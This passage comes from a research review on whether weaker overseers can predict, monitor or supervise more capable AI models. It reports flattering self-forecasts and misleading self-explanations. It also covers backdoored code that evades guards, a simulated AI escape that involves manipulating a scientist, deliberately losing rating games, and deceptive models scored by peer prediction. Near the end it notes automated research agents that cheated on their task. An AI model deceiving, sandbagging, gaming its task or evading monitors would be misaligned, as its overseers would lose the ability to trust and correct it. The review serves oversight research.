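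Smolin and Wilder also estimated the formula in two domains and applied it to the third, and estimated it from two ways of expressing a trade-off and applied it to the remaining one. The strongest models stayed predictable in both tests, but weaker models became much harder to predict. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't worded as a bet, which the strongest models hardly did.

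One likely reason is that a belief and an instruction together leave only one correct answer. If a model follows instructions reliably, an observer who knows its belief can predict its answer just by comparing two numbers. A weaker model sometimes gets that comparison wrong or reacts to the wording, and these mistakes are hard to predict.

However, the forecast starts from the model's own answers about the same patient, so it doesn't show that a weaker observer can predict a stronger model unaided. The observer needs no medical knowledge and doesn't have to work out what the model will conclude. For the best models, the numerical probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Without that probability, an overseer would have to forecast the model's belief, which a stronger model's greater knowledge and longer reasoning would make difficult. The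 method also depends on honest answers, and these models had no reason to hide what they believed.

Questioning a separate copy of the model may not be enough either. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from which reasoning the model had already written. Forecasts of the model's decisions were usually better, and sometimes much better, when they used answers given after the same reasoning as the decisions.

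### Past behaviour can leave the next choice open

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much an observer who can watch an agent but not question it can predict about its behaviour after something in the environment changes. They made generous assumptions. The observer knows the agent's goal and has complete statistics on what follows each action. The agent has a world model, meaning a picture of what causes what, and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff according to that model. Its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.

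Bellot and colleagues illustrate the problem with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the past, 40% of patients had good blood pressure. Half of these patients did well on A, and all of them did well on B. Among the remaining 60%, a third did well on either treatment. Overall, A helped 40% of patients and B helped 60%, so the AI prescribes B.

Now suppose that every patient also takes a drug that gives them good blood pressure. It is tempting to conclude that everyone will do well on B. But the patients whose blood pressure used to be poor may differ in other ways, and nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment once it is good. Two world models fit the past equally well:

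| | Do well on A | Do well on B | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patients | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the new drug, if it makes B work for most of the others | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the new drug, if it makes A work for all of the others | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer doesn't know which world model the AI has learned, so can't tell which treatment it will choose. To be certain that the AI will prefer B, the observer would need

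(share with good blood pressure who did well, among patients given B) + (share with good blood pressure who did badly, among patients given A) > 1

The shares here are 40% and 20%, which add up to only 60%. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, neither share can exceed the proportion of past patients whose blood pressure was good. The sum can then exceed 100% only if more than half of past patients had good blood pressure. So the observer can rule out a treatment only if the new situation was common in the old data.

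Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this condition for changes that fix some feature of the environment. Whenever it fails for every pair of actions, some world models fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different choices. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, past behaviour doesn't rule out any action. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities, while not knowing its exact goal widens them. If its real goal could be unrelated to the one the observer sees, past behaviour again doesn't rule out any action.

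Even an observer much more intelligent than the agent couldn't tell the two world models apart from the same data. The difficulty depends on the observer only watching. If the AI answered honestly, the observer could find out which world model it has with one question about how well it expects each treatment to work. Smolin and Wilder could predict decisions in a new domain because they had the AI's other answers about each new case.

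### Asking the model, or looking at other models

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compares fifteen ways of forecasting a model's behaviour, including asking the model itself, across nine evaluations. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Another measures how often it picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. In a third, the model works as an airline assistant whose customers keep demanding things that company policy forbids.

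Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of how often the model abandons correct answers, for example, each exam subject is a condition, and a good forecast identifies the subjects where this happens most. Blandfort and Pawar scored each forecast by its correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

They tested twelve model entries. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. The table shows average correlations for eight of the methods.

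| Source of the forecast | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| An outside analyst model, shown the target's record | 0.28 |
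| Other models' forecasts about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Seeing the exact questions improved predictions, but models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They predicted it no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, and their answers fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 compared with 0.27).

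The models gave flattering forecasts when asked about themselves. On evaluations of harmful behaviour, their forecasts were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject. A model's statement that it would not do something is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave.

The most accurate method uses other models' test results instead of a forecaster's judgment. Researchers run those models through the same conditions and assume that the new one will behave like them. The method's average error was 18 percentage points, compared with 23 for forecasting models that saw the exact questions and 25 for those that saw only a description. It could be useful to an overseer who has tested several older models and has to decide about a new one.

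Predicting a new model's behavior from the average of its predecessors works only where models behave alike. The correlation was 0.89 for choosing wrong answers that earn more points, but −0.09 for breaking the airline's policy, where models differed most. None of the fifteen methods did better than 0.24 on the airline test. Each model had only seven scored conditions in that test, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the average will not reveal a dangerous behavior that sets a new model apart from its predecessors.

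Researchers can also invent scenarios similar to the real ones and see what the model does in them. This was the most expensive method, and its average correlation was only 0.14. But it worked best of all, with a correlation of 0.56, in scenarios where an AI agent could resort to blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die. When the program that invented the scenarios saw the real ones first, the correlation fell to 0.27. The new versions copied the format of the originals but rarely recreated the pressure that made models misbehave.

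### An older analyst forecasting newer models

Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, was the outside analyst throughout this study. It received each target's name and its measured rates in some conditions, then forecast the target's rates in others. Three targets were newer, leading models, so their results show how well a weaker model forecast stronger ones. Blandfort and Pawar presented the record to the analyst in two ways.

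| Target | Record given as separate examples | Record given as one text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Average of these six | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Average of the six smaller entries | 0.25 | 0.30 |

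The analyst forecast the stronger models at least as well as the smaller ones. It did worst on Claude Sonnet 5, a later model from its own family. The six leading entries saw the exact questions and predicted themselves with an average correlation of 0.27. The analyst, an older model that had their records, did slightly better.

These are still poor forecasts, and the differences between targets are too small to support strong conclusions. The set of scored evaluations also varies between entries. In four cases, for example, a leading model never misbehaved in any test condition. Blandfort and Pawar left these cases out because there was no pattern to predict, although a forecast of "never" would have been exactly right.

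The record seems to matter more than who reads it. In a separate test, each of the six smaller models read the records of all six and forecast the rest of their behaviour. They did no better with their own record (0.24) than with the others' (0.25). When Claude Sonnet 4 received only a model's name, its forecasts fitted that model no better than they fitted the others. This is good news for overseers, who can keep records without being smarter than the system. But a record is useful only if the system keeps behaving as it did, and Bellot and colleagues' example shows how a record can stop being a reliable guide in a new situation.

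### Can models explain themselves?

Self-prediction looked more promising in 2024. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models on 30,000 examples to predict simple properties of their own answers, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. GPT-4o's accuracy on new tasks rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. Binder and colleagues interpret Llama's advantage as introspection, meaning it had access to facts about itself that weren't in its training data.

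*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers a simpler explanation. Two models with different training data or built-in tendencies will differ in both their behavior and their predictions. These differences may let a model predict itself better than the other model can, without introspecting.

The trained models also failed on longer tasks, such as predicting features of a story they would write. Blandfort and Pawar later trained four newer models to predict the models' own behaviour. The models got better at the predictions they were trained on, but the training also changed their behaviour, and the improvement did not carry over broadly to other tests.

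A model's explanation of a decision it has just made is more useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each answer. Five models, several of them among the 18, then predicted each model's answer to a similar question with at most two details changed, once with the explanation and once without it. Most of the predictors were smaller than the strongest targets, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the experiment is a fairly direct test of weaker observers.

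The researchers measured the share of wrong predictions that explanations removed:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 30% of the errors. The actual reductions ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the target. In families of openly available models, larger models tended to give more useful explanations. The leading commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

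Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model knows something special about itself by replacing its explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations removed more errors, even when the other model was stronger, but the difference was only 2 to 4 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, self-explanations removed 35.9% of errors and explanations from other models removed 31.7%. About nine tenths of the benefit therefore came from reasons that another model could also have given. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models mostly describe AI systems in general.

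Some explanations made predictions worse. For 5 to 15% of the questions, depending on the target, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would drive on again.

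Leading models gave such misleading explanations less often (about 6 to 9%) than the smallest ones (13 to 15%). But none of the models had a clear reason to mislead anyone. An overseer who relied on explanations from a model with such a reason could do much worse than this experiment suggests.

### Forecasting a model's activations

An overseer with access to a model's internals can predict its behavior without relying on what it writes. As a model reads a prompt, it produces activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) tested whether, before the model writes its first word, an observer can use these activations to predict what it will do.

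Researchers collected four answers to each of 500,000 prompts from Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, and averaged the model's activations over each answer. They then trained smaller programs to forecast that average from the model's activations as it processed the prompt. Because a model can answer the same prompt in several ways, some programs also forecast how much the answers would vary.

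The forecasts kept improving up to the full 500,000 prompts, and they carried over to two collections of prompts that were new to the programs. But they were too cautious, varying about 30 to 50% more than the real answers on familiar kinds of prompts and 55 to 95% more on unfamiliar ones.

The forecasts were of average activations, not actions, so the researchers also used them to predict unwanted behaviour such as deception. They trained a detector on activations from real answers and applied it to the forecast activations. In all four groups of behaviour, at least one version of this method did better than predicting the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations, although some gains were small. Another language model decided which answers counted as unwanted, with little human checking.

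The most relevant test used Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model than Qwen3.5-9B. Its activations while reading a prompt forecast Qwen3.5-9B's answer activations almost as well as Qwen3.5-9B's own prompt activations did. They also worked nearly as well for Gemma 4 12B, which a different company built. A weaker model's activations while reading the same prompt must therefore contain much of the information that determines the general character of a stronger model's answer.

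But He and Jiralerspong first had to train the forecasting programs on the stronger model's answers, so the older model didn't predict the newer one's behavior unaided. The models were also close in size. An average over a whole answer can hide the part that matters, such as a single harmful line in a long program.

### Does a wider capability gap make forecasts worse?

A direct test would give the same information to predictors of different strengths and have them all forecast the same targets. None of the experiments above reports its results by the size of the gap in strength between predictor and target. Blandfort and Pawar had six models forecast one another from their records, but the only comparison they made was between each model's forecasts of itself and its forecasts of others. Mayne and colleagues used five predictors and 18 targets, but their main results average over the predictors.

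The closest evidence is about predicting outcomes. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a program that takes a few of a model's benchmark scores and predicts the rest, using the scores of other models. Across 84 models, it predicted higher-scoring models more accurately than lower-scoring ones. This may be partly because scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary. The program was also more accurate when it had learned from models released shortly before the model being predicted.

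*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether the way a new model solves easy problems can be used to forecast how well it will do on harder ones. For each half-year, the researchers used seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references. A language model judge compared the new models' transcripts with those of the references, using only problems that the models had solved correctly. The researchers converted these comparisons into a forecast of each new model's ability on harder problems.

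For 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, the forecasts' squared error was 5.3 times smaller than that from assuming every new model matched the average reference. None of the three other methods the researchers tried, such as having a judge score each transcript on its own, did significantly better than that assumption. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge made the error three to four times larger in coding, cybersecurity and science.

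These forecasts reached only half a year ahead, and they don't show how well the method works when the judge is much weaker than the models it compares. They are also forecasts of a model's performance rather than its behavior.

The method failed badly at one point when the researchers repeated the test on earlier releases. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. Those models solved problems in a new way, by writing out long chains of reasoning first, and the earlier references didn't show how this would affect performance on harder problems. An overseer whose forecasts have been accurate through several generations of steady improvement could make the same mistake the next time the way models work changes.

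## Can a weaker overseer manage without predicting the stronger agent?

Overseers don't always need to predict what a stronger agent will do. A reviewer who couldn't have predicted a harmful change to a program may still recognise it when reading the code, and someone who doesn't understand a system's behaviour can still stop using the system.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how often weaker language models succeed at tasks like the reviewer's. It treated oversight as a contest between an attacker, which tries to get away with something, and a guard, which tries to stop it. In each of four games, up to 14 models played both roles against every other model.

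### Ratings for guards and attackers

Engels and colleagues converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the guard's rating is G and the attacker's is A, the guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((A − G) / 400))

A guard with the same rating as the attacker wins half the time. A guard rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, one rated 400 points lower wins 9%, and one rated 800 points lower wins 1%.

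Each model has two of these ratings in every game, one for each role. Engels and colleagues measured the sophistication gap on a separate scale, using the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena. On that website, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes partly reflect what people like to read, so they are a rough measure of ability.

A 400-point gap in general rating doesn't have to produce a 400-point gap in a particular game. Engels and colleagues expect skill at a game to stay flat, then rise roughly linearly, then go flat again as general ability increases. Skill is flat at first because a model that can't follow the rules will lose even if it is slightly better than other such models. It goes flat again once a model plays perfectly and can't improve.

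They tested this with a simple game. Two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11 and 16. Each language model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs' ratings followed the expected curve. The most capable models had found the winning strategy, so differences in general ability between them no longer mattered.

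### Why the slope depends on the task

The four oversight games produced very different slopes:

| Game | The guard's task | Attacker's rating as general ability rises | Guard's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers vote to find a hidden killer among them | Rises | Rises faster |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Flat | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a hidden flaw | Rises steeply | Almost flat |
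| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Almost flat | Rises |

In Debate, one of the two debaters always argues for the right answer, so more persuasive debaters don't necessarily mislead the judge more often. But the evidence is limited to 20 questions from each of four collections, and the judges' ratings barely rose on one of those collections.

The steep slope in Backdoor Code, which makes it look like the worst case for an overseer, reflects the attackers' programming ability. The attacker has to alter a program so that it still passes its original tests, gives a wrong output on one input of the attacker's choice, and doesn't make the guard suspicious. Weaker attackers often failed to write a working backdoor, so the guard won by default. Stronger attackers wrote more working backdoors, which raised their ratings, but their working backdoors were no more likely to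 get past the guard. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that detection gets harder as the gap widens. However, these backdoors were simpler than real ones, which can be spread across several files, and Engels and colleagues note that people would often find the backdoors in the experiment obvious.

In Wargames, another language model narrates five simulated months and then decides whether the AI escaped. In 12% of the narrator's stories, the AI tries to manipulate a scientist called Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot website. Stronger attackers used much the same strategies as weaker ones, which may be why they didn't win more often.

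A human overseer doesn't become more capable with each new generation of models, so the attacker's slope matters most. It determines how quickly the overseer's chance of success falls as the models improve. If the slope is zero, a more capable attacker is no harder to beat.

### Passing trust up a chain of models

A weak guard might avoid facing the strongest attacker directly by using nested oversight, in which it checks a model that is only slightly stronger. If that model passes, it becomes the guard for a stronger one, and so on up to the target. Every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

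Suppose that in a game each extra point of general rating adds one point of skill in either role, and that equally able players are evenly matched. A guard then has a 9.1% chance against an attacker 400 points above it. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points raises the chance at each step to 24%, but both steps succeed only 5.8% of the time. If the game instead gives guards a 400-point advantage over equally able attackers, a single step across the same gap succeeds 50% of the time, a chain of two steps 58% and a chain of three 56%. A chain is worth building only if the game favours the guard, and adding too many steps lowers its chance of success.

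Engels and colleagues used the slopes from their four games to estimate the chance of success across a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

The figure for Debate is high mostly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The estimate is less than two percentage points above that. In the other three games, random players almost never win.

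These estimates are also extrapolations: they extend the fitted lines and assume that neither side's skill levels off. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no guard faced an attacker 400 points above it. The tests were run in early 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best available.

The estimates are lower still for wider gaps. The blog post *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, which covers an earlier version of the work, put the chance of success near zero for gaps above about 1,000 points. In the final version, Debate's success rate levels off at about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

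### Winning is different from predicting

A guard in Backdoor Code reads a finished program and answers yes or no, without forecasting anything. A debate judge can likewise reach the right verdict without anticipating any of the arguments. Prediction may also not help, since a guard could correctly expect the attacker to hide a flaw and still not find it.

Some wins have little to do with the guard, such as when an attacker's code doesn't work. These curves therefore can't supply the missing evidence on how prediction error grows with the capability gap.

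The ratings do offer a form of outcome prediction, because someone who knows both can estimate how likely oversight is to succeed before the contest starts. But the estimate depends on the models trying to win the games used to rate them. Engels and colleagues told their attackers to be deceptive, and presumably those attackers tried to win. A model that lost test games on purpose would be rated too low, and its overseer would be overconfident.

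### Sensing a deception without understanding it

The guards knew that they had an opponent, but a player with too few layers of belief may be unable to represent the one it faces, and so may not realise that it is being deceived. Alon and colleagues designed ℵ-IPOMDP to help such players. (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph, and an IPOMDP is a standard mathematical model of agents that hold beliefs about each other's beliefs.) ℵ-IPOMDP adds an alarm that goes off when behaviour fits none of the player's explanations, and a defensive strategy for the player to follow when that happens.

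They tested it with simulated players in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers a share of it to a receiver. If the receiver accepts, the two split the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything.

The receiver knows of two kinds of sender, random and selfish. A random sender makes random offers. A selfish sender wants to keep as much as it can, so it opens with an offer close to zero and raises it after each rejection until it reaches its limit. The receiver should therefore reject low offers from a selfish sender to push them up, but accept whatever a random sender offers, since rejecting it achieves nothing.

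A sender with one more layer of belief can exploit this. It opens with a fairly generous offer that a selfish sender would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. A random sender is as likely to produce one sequence of offers as any other, so the low offers don't change the receiver's belief. Depending on its limit, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

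The alarm relies on two tests. One checks whether the sequence of offers is typical of any sender the receiver knows. The receiver simulates many sequences from each kind of sender and compresses them with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so if a sender keeps making the same low offer, its sequence shrinks too much to be random.

The other test compares the receiver's earnings with what each kind of sender would have paid. Random offers average half a unit, so a receiver that accepts all 12 should earn about six units. If it earns only two, the sender probably isn't random. The receiver permanently rules out any kind of sender that fails either test. When none are left, it rejects every offer for the rest of the game.

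That punishment costs the receiver money too, but it works as a threat. The deeper sender can simulate the receiver, so it can predict what will set off the alarm and has a reason to avoid it. In the simulations, the sender still pretended to be random, but it had to make more varied and generous offers. The ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

### The same alarm in a zero-sum game

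Alon and colleagues also tested the alarm in their game with two payoff tables, where only the row player knows which table applies. Each number in the tables is the row player's gain and the column player's loss.

| Row player's choice | Table 1: left, middle, right | Table 2: left, middle, right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, −2 |
| Bottom | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

Suppose the first table applies. An honest row player prefers the top row, which reveals the table, so the column player picks the middle and nobody gains. A deceptive row player plays the bottom row instead. This misleads a shallow column player about which table applies, so it picks left and loses 4.

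A column player with still more layers recognizes the bluff and picks right, and the row player loses 2 each round. Because the row player cannot represent such an opponent, it attributes the strange choices to random error and keeps bluffing.

With the alarm, the row player notices that the column player's moves don't fit any opponent it knows. It switches to the top row, which has the better worst case because it can't lose anything there. The column player's best reply is the middle column, and both players end up with zero. The row player stops its losses without working out what its opponent was doing. It also stops bluffing, because the top row happens to be the honest choice.

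### When the alarm goes off for the wrong reason

The results depend heavily on how sensitive the alarm is. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings in the ultimatum game, and none was best against every sender. Strict settings made the receiver mistake truly random senders for impostors, so it turned down money it could have kept. Against one deceptive sender, some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half.

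False alarms can also occur when the receiver's model of ordinary senders is slightly wrong or an honest sender makes a mistake. Even unexpected generosity can trigger the alarm as designed. A deceiver that knows how the alarm works can stay just inside its limits, and the receiver can't tell from the alarm what the deceiver wants.

False alarms would be a serious problem for anyone overseeing a more capable AI system. Like Deep Blue, such a system may surprise people because it has found something better, so an alarm for unfamiliar behaviour would go off for good work as well as sabotage.

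Comparing earnings with expectations avoids part of this problem, because an overseer can check whether results are as good as promised without understanding how the system achieved them. But this catches only deceptions that make results worse early on. A hidden flaw in a program may do no damage for months, and Alon and colleagues themselves warn of agents that behave generously until a final betrayal.

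The defensive strategy also needs a safe option. The receiver can refuse every offer, and the row player has a row that never loses. Halevy and colleagues' participants had a secure $12 to fall back on when they couldn't predict their opponent. An overseer can choose not to use the system, but people lose more from that choice as they come to depend on the system.

### Using strong models to check one another

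A weak overseer with access to several strong models can also compare their answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, ICLR 2026) adapts peer prediction, a method economists developed to get people to answer honestly when nobody can check the answers.

In their conference slides, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle: how many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is 4. The obvious answer is 3, because the large circle's circumference is three times as long, but following the curve adds a full turn. The person who set the puzzle for a 1982 college entrance exam got the answer wrong.

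Suppose Alice answers 4 and predicts that Bob will say 3, while Bob answers 3 and predicts that Alice will also say 3. Only Alice predicted the other's answer correctly, so someone who knows no geometry can guess that she understands the puzzle better. This guess relies on the same asymmetry in prediction that makes oversight difficult.

If people earned rewards for predicting others and for being hard to predict, Alice could cheat by answering the puzzle at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore don't ask the strong models for predictions. The strong models only answer the question, and a separate, usually much weaker model does the predicting. (The paper calls this model the expert, but "judge" is less confusing.)

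The judge first estimates how likely Bob's answer is, then estimates it again after reading Alice's. Alice's score is

ln P(Bob's answer, given Alice's answer) − ln P(Bob's answer)

If Alice's answer raises the judge's estimate from 20% to 60%, she scores ln 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, she scores −0.7. The method repeats this for every pair of models and every judge. The judge never has to decide whether an answer is correct. In the experiments, the answers were usually 300 to 1,000 words long and included the reasoning, so one answer could contain a lot of information that helped predict another.

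### What has to be true for honesty to pay

Qiu and colleagues assume that, before any model answers, all the models, including the judge, assign the same probability to each combination of answers. Under this strong assumption, they prove that no model can raise its score by lying if the others are honest, and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher score than the honest one.

Models with different training are unlikely to agree so exactly. A second proof doesn't require this, but it does need enough answering models and judges, drawn from the same broad population, whose expectations don't differ too much. With many different judges, a lie that exploits one judge's expectations is less likely to be rewarded.

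Both proofs are about a model that lies alone. A group of models that lied together could still do well.

The slides describe another weakness, which matters most for the strongest model. If Alice knows something that doesn't affect anyone else's answer, revealing it won't help the judge predict those answers, so she has no reason to mention it. A large and varied group makes it harder for her to be sure that nobody else knows, but Qiu and colleagues say they aren't satisfied with this fix.

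### How peer prediction fares as the gap widens

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The judge used for scoring had 135 million parameters, making it about 60 times smaller than the Llama model. Retraining on its scores restored most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than having a judge with seven billion parameters grade the answers directly.

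The researchers also tested how well scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones as the gap widened, measuring the gap by the ratio of the models' sizes. Direct grading did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the gap grew and still worked when the size ratio exceeded 100.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the judge to a juror. A juror who can work out the truth alone learns little from a witness. One who can't must rely on the testimony, so an honest witness helps more and a dishonest one does more damage. The difference between the two witnesses' scores grows, and the dishonest witness becomes easier to spot.

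Other results in the same paper are less clear. The table shows how closely each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct, for answering models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes-or-no result tend to be low even for a good method.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
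| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Small judges did better with peer prediction and large ones with direct grading. The highest correlation came from the largest judge grading directly, so an overseer capable enough to grade the answers should probably grade them directly. The juror explanation could account for why peer prediction would stop working for large judges, but not for why correct answers would start to score lower than wrong ones.

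The choice of judge also matters, apart from its size. In another test, the researchers told one copy of a model to be honest and another to deceive. A 360-million-parameter judge scored the honest copy higher on 54% of questions when the copies were its own size, and on 79% when they were seven-billion-parameter Qwen models. But a three-billion-parameter judge scored the honest copy of the same Qwen model higher on only 44% of questions. The best result in the test, 81%, came from a judge larger than the models it scored.

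The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was strong in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82) but almost zero in the humanities (0.02). In general knowledge it was −0.56, so an overseer relying on the scores would have favoured the worse answers.

Oversight can also fail when too many of the models lie. When a seven-billion-parameter judge scored answers from four models, deceptive answers got higher scores than honest ones once two of the models were lying. A much smaller judge still favoured the honest models when two lied, but gave mixed results when three did. Several copies of one AI system might well lie in the same way, so an overseer would need models that are unlikely to share a reason to deceive.

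Most of the deception in these experiments came from models that were instructed to deceive. The researchers also tested a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, and small judges again did better than large ones. But peer prediction needs several models to answer the same question, and it ranks the answers only after the models have given them, so it can't be used to predict what an agent will do when it acts alone.

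### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

An overseer may also have to train a model whose work it can't fully check. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4 on the often mistaken answers of a model at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 made about half the improvement over this weak teacher that it would have made by learning from correct answers, and nearly 80% when training also encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. Models typically achieved only about 10% when learning which chatbot replies people prefer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes having AI agents look for better methods, using two small Qwen models as teacher and student. Two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached 23% on the same measure, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five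 days. The agents' best method also achieved 94% in mathematics and 47% in coding, but one of their methods made no significant difference when the researchers tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. Some agents cheated, for example by ignoring the weak teacher and having the student choose the most common answer to a maths problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that none of them had predicted these tricks, although they detected them afterwards and disqualified the results.
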